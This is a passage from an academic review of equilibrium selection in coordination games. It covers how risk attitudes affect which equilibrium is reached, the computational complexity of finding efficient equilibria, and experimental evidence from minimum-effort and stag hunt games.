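Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they choose action 1, where each gets 4 instead of 3. Action 2 is safer because it always gives at least 2. A player who compares expected payoffs chooses action 1 only if at least 60% of the population does, so if all mistakes are equally likely, learning leads the population to action 2 in the long run.

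Mohammadi and colleagues prove that games of this kind have a cutoff for *r*. Above it, a large enough population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and below it, the safe one. In the example, the cutoff is about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely. At that cutoff, a player values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5, his expected payoff from action 2 against the same opponents, instead of at 2. Under log-linear learning, the cutoff is about 0.42. In our larger stag hunt, with equally likely mistakes, hunters would have to value an even chance of 90 or 20 at about 62.5 instead of 55 before all-stag became stochastically stable.

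Risk attitudes don't affect which equilibrium is reached if the one with the higher payoff also uses the safer action. But they can matter when two groups prefer different equilibria. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 players each, where one equilibrium gives members of the first population a payoff of 7 and members of the second 5, and the other gives them 4 and 6. They ran the process 250 times for each combination of risk attitudes, with 1,500 revisions per run. The more risk-seeking they made the first population, the more runs ended near the equilibrium it prefers, which also has the higher total payoff. The level of risk-seeking at which the outcome shifted to that equilibrium also depended on the second population's attitude to risk.

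## How hard is it to compute an efficient equilibrium?

Log-linear learning can take exponentially long to reach the outcome with the highest potential, and that outcome may not be efficient. A planner might instead try to compute a good equilibrium. The planner could look for any equilibrium, the one with the highest potential, or the one with the highest welfare. In the stag hunt, each of these can be found by checking four outcomes. But a game with a hundred players and two strategies each has about 10³⁰ outcomes, too many for any computer to check one by one.

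### What "hard" means

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) gives the example of a company that must choose 15 of its 150 employees for a committee whose members all get along. Checking one proposed committee takes only 105 comparisons, but there are about 10²⁰ possible committees.

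Problems like this, where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, make up the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

Finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game requires a different measure of difficulty, because such an equilibrium always exists and improving moves always lead to one. The class PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems where the goal is to find a solution that no single small change can improve. A computer must be able to quickly evaluate any solution and find an improving change if there is one. The hardest problems in PLS are called PLS-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

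### Any equilibrium

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. Their simplest proof starts from a problem equivalent to dividing people into two teams. Certain trios have a weight, which counts against a division if all three members are on the same team. A division is a solution if no single person can lower the total weight counted against it by switching teams.

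To turn the puzzle into a congestion game, we give each trio one resource per team. The resource causes no delay for one or two users, but if all three use it, each has a delay equal to the trio's weight. A player who joins a team uses that team's resource for every trio she belongs to. The potential is the total weight of the trios whose members are all on one team, so the equilibria are exactly the solutions of the puzzle. Earlier work had shown that the puzzle is PLS-complete. Fabrikant and colleagues extended the result to congestion games where all players have the same strategies, and to road networks where players have different starting points and destinations.

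Improving moves can take a long time to reach an equilibrium because one player's move can give others a reason to undo theirs. Suppose ten people stand in a line next to an eleventh who never switches teams. Each of the ten wants to be on a different team from both neighbours, but cares more about the neighbour nearer the eleventh person. Everyone starts on the same team. If turns pass down the line, starting with the person next to the eleventh, they reach an equilibrium in five moves. Now suppose the person at the far end moves first and turns pass up the line. If everyone behind the latest person to move readjusts before the next person up the line moves, reaching an equilibrium takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 moves.

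In this line, a good order of moves keeps the path short. But Fabrikant and colleagues show that some congestion games have starting points from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This requires very large or very finely graded costs. If all costs are whole numbers, each move lowers the potential by at least 1, so the number of moves can't exceed the initial potential. However, a 30-digit cost is short to write down but allows about 10³⁰ moves.

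Finding an equilibrium that players can reach through improving moves from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. An observer who knows the game and the players' current choices may therefore have no fast way to work out where those moves could lead.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't remove the difficulty. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that finding an outcome where no player can cut their cost by a given factor, such as 2, is still PLS-complete. Allowing mixed equilibria helps somewhat. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proves that finding an equilibrium, mixed or pure, is exactly as hard as finding a point where gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill,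 stops on a smooth function. This equilibrium problem is among the hardest that belong to both PLS and PPAD, the class that describes the difficulty of finding a mixed equilibrium in general two-player games.

Games in which all drivers have the same starting point and destination, and costs never fall as traffic grows, are an important easy case. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with as many parallel lanes as there are drivers, each holding one driver. The first lane's cost is the road's cost to a lone driver, the second lane's is the road's cost to each of two drivers, and so on. A computer can quickly find the way to send all the drivers through this new network at the lowest total cost, a standard problem called minimum-cost flow.

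With four drivers, the narrow road, which takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, becomes four lanes that take 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The wide road becomes four lanes that take 25 minutes each. The four fastest lanes take 10, 20, 25 and 25 minutes, and using them puts two drivers on each road, which is the equilibrium found earlier. Their total, 80, is Rosenthal's sum for that equilibrium, so the method finds an equilibrium that minimises the potential.

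### The best potential

The lanes no longer work if players share the price of a link, because each player's share falls as others join. A link priced at 1 would become lanes priced at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a lone user would take the cheapest lane instead of paying the full price. *Non-Cooperative Multicast and Facility Location Games*, by Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues, proves that finding the equilibrium with the lowest potential is NP-hard when players connect to a common source through two-way links and split the price of each link equally.

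Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, found that two features largely determine the difficulty. One is the number of resources a player can use at once, and the other is whether all players have the same options. For costs that never fall as more players use a resource, they give this classification:

| Most resources used at once | Same options for all | Different options |
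|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | fast |
| 2 | fast | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A network where everyone makes the same trip is an exception to the last row, because routes through a network have extra structure that the lane method uses.

If costs never rise with use and all players have the same options, some potential minimiser has everyone choosing the same strategy. Suppose two strategies are in use and the first costs its users at least as much as the second. Everyone on the first can switch to the second, one at a time, without raising the potential. Finding a potential minimiser therefore only requires comparing the outcomes where all players choose the same strategy. When players have different options, the problem becomes NP-hard, even if each player only chooses between two individual resources.

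For the hard cases with rising costs, Bilò and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing that approximately minimises total cost. They replace the cost of a resource with *x* users by the average of its costs with 1, 2, …, *x* users. On the narrow road, two drivers would then each have a cost of 15 instead of 20, and their total of 30 is what that road contributes to the potential. The total cost in the new game therefore equals the potential of the original game, so the algorithm can be applied directly.

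The algorithm comes arbitrarily close to guaranteeing a potential of at most 1.5 times the minimum with affine costs, 2.83 times with quadratic costs and 6.75 times with cubic costs. No fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. The best guarantees for total cost are weaker, at 2, 5 and 15 times the minimum for the same three cases.

An outcome with a low potential need not be an equilibrium, but it is a good place for players to start, because improving moves can only lower the potential. If the total cost is never more than *A* times the potential, it never exceeds *A* times the initial potential as the players move, even if they need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium.

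The advantage is large when players share the cost of links. Suppose a planner can't find the cheapest network but finds one that costs twice as much, and the players start there. With a thousand players, the potential is at most about 7.5 times the total cost, so the total cost never exceeds about 15 times the optimum, while the worst equilibrium can cost a thousand times the optimum. With affine costs, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is weaker than the bound of 2.5 that already holds for every equilibrium.

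Chekuri and colleagues also studied what happens without a planner when players join an empty network one at a time, each choosing the cheapest available path, and then keep switching to cheaper paths. With the links priced at 10 and 1, the first player takes the cheap link and everyone follows. In any two-way network with *n* players, the final cost is at most on the order of √*n* · (log *n*)² times the optimum. In some networks, it is at least on the order of log *n*/log log *n* times the optimum.

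### The highest welfare

Finding the best equilibrium is hard even with two players. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with at least a given level of welfare. The difficulty comes from mixed equilibria. If each player has a thousand strategies, a computer can easily check all million cells of the table for pure equilibria, but it can't check every combination of strategies that the players might mix because there are far too many.

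In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm show that finding a good equilibrium can be as hard as solving satisfiability, an NP-hard logic problem. An instance of satisfiability has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses, such as "the first is true or the second is false". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

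In their game, each player can name a variable with a value, name a variable without a value, name a clause, or opt out. If both name values that don't contradict each other, each gets *n* − 1. If both opt out, each gets a tiny amount ε. If only one opts out, that player gets *n* − 1 and the other gets nothing.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, there is an equilibrium where both players choose at random among its *n* values, and each gets *n* − 1. If the assignment violates a clause, a player can do better by naming that clause, which gives a payoff of *n* against any value that doesn't satisfy it. A player can also do better by naming a variable without a value if the other player too rarely chooses a value for that variable. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium is for both players to opt out.

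Opting out is a strict equilibrium and is easy to find, but finding a better equilibrium means solving the puzzle. Because ε can be as small as we like, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the highest equilibrium welfare unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

This result applies to exact equilibria. If players may have a small incentive to deviate, a known method finds an approximate equilibrium with high welfare in time that grows faster than any fixed power of the game's size but much more slowly than exponentially. *How hard is it to approximate the best nash equilibrium?* gives evidence that no truly fast method can find such an equilibrium.

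### Matching is easier than differing

These constructions are artificial, but similar problems arise in simple games on social networks. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) considers people who each choose one of two actions and use it in a two-player game with every neighbour. In each network, either all neighbours want to match, as when they adopt a technology, or all want to differ, as when one person's contribution to a public good makes a neighbour's unnecessary.

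| Task | Neighbours want to match | Neighbours want to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare of any outcome | fast | NP-hard |
| Highest potential | fast | NP-hard |
| Highest welfare of any equilibrium | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When neighbours want to match, a computer can add one point to the network for each of the two actions, give each link a weight, and find the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates the two points. Everyone still connected to a point takes its action. With suitable weights, this maximises welfare or potential, and fast methods for finding such a cut have long existed. When neighbours want to differ, the aim is instead to divide people into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

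Even when everyone wants to match, finding the best equilibrium is hard if people disagree about which action is better. Deligkas and colleagues prove this for the language game, which has two groups. For example, members of the first group might get 0.6 for each neighbour they match on action *a* and 0.4 for each they match on *b*, while members of the second group get 0.1 and 0.9.

A woman in the first group has two neighbours from her own group who use *a* and two from the other group who use *b*. If she uses *a*, she gets 1.2 and her neighbours get a total of 1.2 from their games with her. If she uses *b*, she gets 0.8 and they get 1.8. The combined payoff is higher with *b*, at 2.6 instead of 2.4, but she would switch to *a*. Finding the best equilibrium means accounting for all such incentives at once. This is easy if both groups prefer the same action, because everyone can use it,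 or if each group gets nothing from matching on the other's favourite. In all other cases, it is NP-hard.

### Refined equilibria

To try to avoid the worst equilibria, a planner might look only for those that survive small mistakes. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that finding a pure trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete, as is finding a pure proper equilibrium. In this sense, finding either kind is no harder than finding an arbitrary pure equilibrium.

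Their method has players take turns choosing best replies and treats the probability of a mistake, ε, as a symbol instead of a number. Suppose ten players are on the link priced at 10, and each may end up on the link priced at 1 by mistake. If we ignore terms in ε² and higher, a player who stays expects to pay 1 + ε, and one who switches expects to pay 1 − 4.5ε. The constant terms are equal, so the terms in ε determine the best reply, which is to switch. In networks where everyone makes the same trip, the lane method also works with such symbolic costs, provided the number of routes using each road is known.

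Checking whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect can be harder than finding one that is. To check an ordinary pure equilibrium, a computer only has to try each player's alternatives. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that verifying that a pure outcome is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard, even with three players who always receive the same payoff. Finding some perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy if the payoffs are listed in a table, because the computer can add one pattern of small mistakes and look up the outcome with the highest expected payoff. To reject a proposed equilibrium, however, it has to rule out every pattern of mistakes.

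Allowing for mistakes can also make the path to equilibrium exponentially longer or shorter. In one construction, trios of players make decisions by majority vote. Once a trio is unanimous, no member can change its decision alone, so players making ordinary best replies soon stop changing their votes. If a player allows for a partner's mistake, her own vote might matter, and the group may go through exponentially many further changes. In another construction, two players can unlock a large prize for everyone by choosing the same action. Neither can unlock it alone, and the others may meanwhile follow an exponentially long path. If each allows for the chance that the other will choose the action by mistake, both choose it and the group quickly reaches an equilibrium.

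Refined equilibria can be far more efficient than other Nash equilibria. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose the first action, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second action is also an equilibrium, but it gives them nothing, so the price of anarchy is infinite. Only the good equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, so the price of anarchy for perfect equilibria is 1. Gradient descent from a random starting point would almost always avoid the bad equilibrium in this game. But Anagnostides and colleagues give another game with two players and two actions where gradient descent often ends at a poor equilibrium, while a version that allows for mistakes reaches the best one.

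In congestion games, the refinements do much less to rule out inefficient equilibria. In the triangle network, four players can travel directly at a total cost of 4 or take detours at a total cost of 10. On the detours, every player is indifferent about switching, so adding 0.01 to each player's cost of travelling directly makes the detours a strict equilibrium, which survives all these refinements. The detours still cost 10 in total and direct travel now costs 4.04, so the ratio is about 2.48. By making the added cost smaller, we can bring the ratio as close as we like to 2.5, the upper limit for all equilibria with affine costs.

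Anagnostides and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of the worst perfect equilibrium, for polynomial costs of any degree, from the hardness of computing the optimum. Finding a perfect equilibrium is a local-search problem. With quadratic costs, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total cost less than 5 times the optimum. If every perfect equilibrium were better than that, local search would solve an NP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP, the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Most computer scientists think the two classes differ. If they do, the worst perfect equilibrium costs at least about 5 times the optimum with quadratic costs and 15 times with cubic costs. The same bounds apply to proper equilibria.

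### What hardness implies for real groups

A group of people who settle into an equilibrium have in effect computed it, whether they reasoned it out or just reacted to each other. If groups could quickly reach the most efficient equilibrium of every large game, we could solve any problem in NP by turning it into a game and letting people play it. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that we can't expect players of sufficiently large games to always play the most efficient equilibrium, whether they are naive learners or game theorists with the best computers. Roughgarden argues that when players have limited ability to reason, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort.

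However, these results concern the worst cases of large problems. They don't rule out fast methods for a particular game or for most games that people play. Some methods for finding equilibria take exponential time in the worst case but are often quick in practice. Players can also sometimes do reasonably well without reaching an equilibrium. For example, the 5/2 bound for affine congestion games also covers no-regret learning.

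Deligkas and colleagues think their results support the idea that people coordinate more easily when they want to match than when they want to differ, but they leave testing this to experiments. They point out that the language game is simple enough to have introduced high-school students to game theory at university open days, although computing its best equilibrium is NP-hard. In the stag hunt and the minimum-effort game, by contrast, the best equilibrium is easy to see, and players fail to reach it because of what they expect each other to do.

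## Which equilibrium do people reach in experiments?

Economists have tested these theories by having people play stag hunts and minimum-effort games for money. In some experiments nearly all the players reach the best equilibrium, and in others nearly all reach the worst.

### Fifteen people and the lowest effort

The best-known result comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played a minimum-effort game for ten rounds without talking. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

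0.20 × min(*e*) − 0.10 × own effort + 0.60.

Measured in units of 20 cents, the payoffs are those of the usual game with an effort cost *c* of one half, plus a constant. Everyone earns $1.30 a round if all choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort in the group.

Crawford (1997) reports in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that 31% of the students chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1, and it had become the most common choice in every group. Other experimenters repeated the game with groups of 6 to 14 and found the same decline.

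Van Huyck and his co-authors then made effort free for five rounds. Choosing 7 could no longer hurt anyone, and 84% of the students chose it at once. By the fifth round, 96% did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, the same students reduced their effort faster than before, and 84% were choosing the lowest level within five rounds. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, takes the success with free effort as evidence that the students understood the game and that doubt about each other caused the collapse in effort.

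In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others to choose high effort. If there are only two effort levels and a cost of one half, high effort has the higher expected payoff when the chance that everyone else chooses it is above one half. In a pair, the other player must therefore choose it with a probability above 50%, while in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must do so with a probability above 95%, if they choose independently.

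Van Huyck and his co-authors also had some of the students play in pairs, at the same cost. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. When partners stayed together, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. A student whose pair is stuck at 1 can choose 7 once, at a loss of $0.60, and hope that the partner follows. If the partner does, each of them earns $0.60 more in every later round. In a group of 15, this works only if all 14 others follow.

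The potential fits these results well, except for the fixed pairs. It is highest at the lowest effort when the number of players times the cost, *nc*, is above 1, and in the large groups *nc* was 7 to 8. When effort was free, *nc* was 0, so the potential was highest at the highest effort. In pairs *nc* was exactly 1, so the potential favoured neither high nor low effort. Fixed partners could influence each other's later choices, but the potential of a single round does not account for this.

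### When the median counts

A year later, the same economists changed the payoff rule. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), each player in a group of nine earned more when the group's median effort was higher, and less the further their own effort was from the median. The best equilibrium was again for everyone to choose 7, which paid each player $1.30. Everyone choosing 4 was also an equilibrium, and it paid each player $1.00.

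Only 15% of players chose 7 in the first round of the main version of this game, and all six groups that played it settled on an inefficient equilibrium, though none fell to the lowest one. Goeree and Holt report that in all twelve sessions, including variants with other payoffs, the first-round median remained the median in every later round.

Crawford explains both results with one model of learning. In its simplest form, each player's next effort is

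*β* × (last announced minimum or median) + (1 − *β*) × (own last effort) + random shock,

where *β* is between 0 and 1 and the shocks reflect players' differing guesses about each other. If 15 efforts are scattered in a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. Everyone moves some of the way down toward it, and new shocks then produce a minimum that is lower still. The median of scattered efforts is usually near their centre, so moving toward it creates no such drift. The model also covers pairs with changing partners. At a cost of one half, raising one's effort pays as long as the partner's effort is more likely than not to be higher, so the best reply is the median effort of the whole population.

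In Crawford's estimates, the shocks start large and shrink to zero as players learn what to expect, after which the group stays where it is. Long-run models of learning instead assume that players never stop making mistakes. Ten rounds in a laboratory are too few to see mistakes move a group from one equilibrium to another, and on Crawford's account the mistakes would have stopped anyway.

There are two reasons to be cautious about how much the first round causes later outcomes. Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may repeat its first outcome because its members differ from those of other groups in some lasting way, such as their attitude to risk, which would draw them to the same outcome whatever had happened first. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, also note that the median game had much heavier penalties for large deviations than the minimum game, and even allowed losses,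 so the change from minimum to median may not account for the entire difference between the two games.

### Changing only the cost of effort

In the large groups, effort was either free or cost half of what it could produce. Making it free also changes the set of equilibria, because a player whose effort is above the minimum no longer gains by reducing it. Goeree and Holt wanted to change the cost without changing the equilibria. In their main experiment, pairs of students at the University of Virginia chose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and each student earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus *c* times their own effort. *c* was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners.

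The best reply to any effort is also the same at both costs, so theories based only on best replies to past play do not predict a difference between the two treatments. The potential does predict one, because *nc* is 0.5 in one treatment and 1.5 in the other.

First-round efforts were spread over the whole range in both treatments, with an average near the middle. By the fifth round, effort was clearly higher when its cost was low. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 in the low-cost treatment and 126 in the high-cost treatment. All the low-cost choices in those rounds were above the midpoint of 140, and almost all the high-cost choices were below it. Effort ended higher in all three low-cost sessions than in any of the three high-cost sessions, which would happen by chance only one time in 20.

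Cost therefore moves choices in the direction the potential predicts, but not as far. The potential is highest at 170 for the low cost and 110 for the high one. Goeree and Holt ran two more sessions of twenty rounds to see whether players were still moving toward these values, and found no such movement after the sixth or seventh round.

### Stochastic potential

To get predictions between the limits, Goeree and Holt use what they call stochastic potential. It is the expected potential plus a bonus for randomness:

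stochastic potential = expected potential + *μ* × entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out the players' choices are, and is greatest when all efforts are equally likely. The number *μ* (mu) measures the noise in people's choices. At *μ* = 0 only the potential matters, and as *μ* grows, the best distribution becomes more even.

Let *F*(*e*) be the share of players with an effort below *e*, and *f*(*e*) the density of efforts at *e*, which tells us how common efforts close to *e* are. For pairs, the distribution that maximises stochastic potential satisfies

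*μ* × *f*′(*e*)/*f*(*e*) = 1 − *F*(*e*) − *c*.

The right side is what a player gains by raising effort slightly above *e*. The increase raises the minimum only if the partner's effort is higher, which has probability 1 − *F*(*e*), but it costs *c* either way. Where the gain is positive, higher efforts are more common than slightly lower ones. The density therefore peaks where three quarters of players are below *e* if *c* is 1/4, and where one quarter are if *c* is 3/4.

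In this distribution, players also choose efforts with higher average payoffs more often, but not always. The frequency of each effort is proportional to *e*^(payoff/*μ*), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and the payoff is what that effort earns on average when the other players' efforts follow the same distribution. Game theorists call this a logit equilibrium. It uses the same rule for mistakes as log-linear learning, with *b* = 1/*μ*, but the players choose at the same time, without seeing their partners' current choices.

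Goeree and Holt estimated *μ* at 7.4 cents from the last three rounds of the six sessions. At this value, an effort that earns 7.4 cents less on average than another is about 37% as likely to be chosen. The predicted average efforts are 154 for the low cost and 126 for the high cost. The close match is a weaker test than it seems, because they estimated *μ* from the same choices it is supposed to explain. They therefore kept *μ* at 7.4 cents and predicted the results of new three-person games.

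| Game | Cost *c* | Predicted average effort | Observed in the last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, minimum | 1/4 | 154 | 159 |
| Pairs, minimum | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Threes, minimum | 1/10 | 154 | stuck at the 170 limit |
| Threes, minimum | 1/2 | 129 | close to the prediction |
| Threes, median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Threes, median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Threes, median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

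An earlier experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer had suggested that coordination gets much harder when a third player joins. They used a cost of one half, at which the third player raises *nc* from 1 to 1.5. In the session with groups of three and a cost of 1/10, everyone moved up to the highest choice, which suggests that the higher cost contributed as much to the difficulty as the third player did.

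Unlike the nine-player median game, the three-player game in the last three rows has no penalty for being away from the median, so if all three players choose the same effort, any one of them can cut back without lowering the median. At a cost of 0.4, the model predicts that choices will cluster near both ends of the range, and about two thirds of them did.

### Where the potential falls short

The model predicts a single average for each game, but sessions of the same game ended far apart. The three high-cost sessions with pairs finished at 131, 112 and 135. In the session that ended at 112, the students had made more extreme choices from the start, and Goeree and Holt suggest that this made them more pessimistic about each other. An equilibrium model does not account for such a history. The model also assumes constant noise, but in the low-cost session with groups of three, the noise disappeared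 and everyone stayed at the top of the range, where the plain potential has its maximum.

The experiments also don't show that the potential predicts behaviour better than rival rules do. With three players and two effort levels, the potential, Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, and the rule of best responding as if each other player tossed a coin all favour high effort at a cost of 0.1 and low effort at a cost of 0.5. Sessions at a cost of 0.3 would be more informative, because the potential then favours high effort and the coin-toss rule favours low effort.

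### Stag hunts with changing partners

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross published the first experiment on the stag hunt itself in 1992. Two stag hunters got 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and a hare hunter always got 800. Players changed partners every round. The basin of attraction of stag is 0.2 in this game, so stag is the better choice only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the partner will also choose it. Without communication, the great majority of choices were hare. In three experiments with this game or a rescaled version of it, stag fell from 41% of choices in the first round to 13% in the eighth.

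The same four economists had published a related experiment in 1990 that added a third strategy to the two in the stag hunt. The third strategy was never the best reply to anything the other player could do, although in some versions two players who both chose it would have earned more than in either equilibrium. Players mostly avoided it, and they didn't reliably reach the better equilibrium either.

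These results, along with those from large minimum-effort groups, led many economists to believe that people play the risk-dominant equilibrium. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by combining data from eight stag hunt experiments, with 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18, and stag in two. In those two, most participants chose stag by the eighth round, as risk dominance predicts. But in several sessions where hare was risk-dominant, every participant chose stag by then. Among games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of participants choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

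The size of the basin explains more of this variation, though far from all of it. By the eighth round, a 0.1 increase in the basin was associated with players choosing stag about 18 percentage points more often, after controlling for which action was risk-dominant. Some of the remaining variation may come from how experimenters matched players. Among games with a basin of 0.2, stag was more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

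### Sixteen games at once

Most of the earlier games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues designed an experiment with a wider range. Seventy students played 15 rounds, each with a different partner. In each round, a pair played sixteen stag hunts, all shown on one screen. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each, but the payoffs varied between games when the partners chose differently. The table shows ten of the sixteen games, with the running example in bold.

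| Lone hare hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets | Basin of stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| **65** | **20** | **0.38** | **47%** | **20%** |
| 65 | 30 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.62 | 73% | 91% |
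| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

Stag-stag pays 30 more than hare-hare in every row, so payoff dominance can't explain why the rates differ. Risk dominance explains them better, but in the fifth row stag is risk-dominant and only 40% chose it in the last round. In the second row hare is risk-dominant, and half the students still chose stag. Students lost little by choosing wrongly in that game, since a hunter loses only 5 by leaving stag-stag and 20 by leaving hare-hare, the smallest losses in any of the sixteen games.

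Subjects again chose stag more often when its basin was larger. The effect was weak for basins below one half, where stag was mostly rare in the last round, and strong for basins above one half. Sessions also differed widely, as they did in the minimum-effort game. In the game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of experienced subjects chose stag in one session, and fewer than 20% did in another.

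The evidence is against fear of risk as the reason people choose hare. Dal Bó and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 other students who earned lottery tickets instead of money. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $35. Because there was only one prize, a player who wanted the best chance of winning it should have maximised expected points, however much he disliked risk. These students chose stag at almost the same rates as those paid in money.

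### The same game on its own

Dal Bó and colleagues also had 68 students play only the stag hunt from the running example for 15 rounds, again with a new partner each time. The share choosing stag had fallen from 47% to 20% when the game was one of sixteen. When it was the only game, more students chose stag in the first round, and the share rose to a high level with experience.

This is hard to explain with the theories of selection. Risk dominance, the potential, slight uncertainty about payoffs and log-linear learning all favour hare-hare in this game. Payoff dominance favours stag-stag, but it fails in many of the other games. None of these theories' predictions depend on the other games on the screen.

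Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about. They tested this with a single, more complicated game, adding three strategies between hare and stag so that there were five equilibria, but behaviour hardly changed. They then looked at the position of each game on the screen and found that students chose stag more often in the first round if it had a large basin in the neighbouring games. People seem to carry over some of their reasoning from one game to the next. But by the last round, when the gap between the two versions was wide, this effect was no longer statistically significant.

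Learning from experience can explain why a gap would widen. In the running game, stag is the better reply if more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the others choose it. Since 47% choose stag at the start, students who respond to what they see should move to hare. A group that starts above 62% should move to stag. In 13 of the sixteen games, the share of stag rose or fell as this rule predicts. Risk dominance correctly predicts the direction in 14, so these games don't distinguish between the two explanations. Playing the game alone is a better test because it changes where people start without changing which action is risk-dominant.

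The stakes may also help explain why more people start with stag when they see only one game. The experimenters paid for one randomly chosen decision, out of 15 for students with a single game and out of 240 for those with sixteen. People may take less care, and so make more mistakes, when a choice is less likely to count. In Kreindler and Young's model, a large population that makes enough mistakes can't sustain stag hunting in this game. This explanation is a conjecture, because Dal Bó and colleagues did not vary the stakes.

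### Payoffs that keep changing

Frederick Rankin, John Van Huyck and Raymond Battalio published an experiment in 2000 in which the payoffs of the stag hunt changed every round. Two stag hunters got 1 each (before scaling), a lone stag hunter got nothing, and hunting hare paid a random amount *x* between 0 and 1. The experimenters also scrambled the action labels so that players couldn't just repeat their earlier choices. Each player played 75 rounds, each time with a partner drawn at random from the same seven people.

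Hare is risk-dominant when *x* is above one half. In the first ten rounds, players chose stag 65% of the time in such games, and 85% when *x* was lower. By the last ten rounds, they chose it about 90% of the time even when hare was risk-dominant. They seem to have learned a general rule of choosing what is best for both, not just a habit for one game. Variety alone can't explain this, since the students with sixteen games also saw many different payoffs. But those students never met a partner twice, while Rankin's players met each of the other seven about ten times.

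Everyone in Rankin's experiment knew the payoffs. In the theory of global games, players' uncertainty about the exact payoffs selects an equilibrium. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this in 2004 with a game modelled on currency attacks. In some sessions all participants learned the state of the economy, and in others each received only a private signal of it. The theory allows many equilibria in the first case and predicts only one in the second.

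Participants behaved only slightly differently with private signals than with common information. In both cases, they came to attack whenever their information was on one side of a threshold. The thresholds were closer to the theory's prediction with private signals, and somewhat nearer to the best equilibrium for the attackers with common information, where they were no harder to predict. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the thresholds moved as the theory predicts. The global-game solution is therefore a useful guide to how people respond to payoffs, even when they have common information, which in theory should restore the other equilibria. It's less clear that the theory correctly explains why people respond this way.

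### Is failure the rule or the exception?

In 2003, Camerer summed up the research by writing, "Coordination failure is common". Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed the first ones and came to the opposite view. They argue that the early designs were unusually hard for the players. Van Huyck and his co-authors used large groups, few rounds, and a rule that let one person spoil the outcome for everyone. Cooper and his co-authors gave players a new partner each time and made hare almost as attractive as stag.

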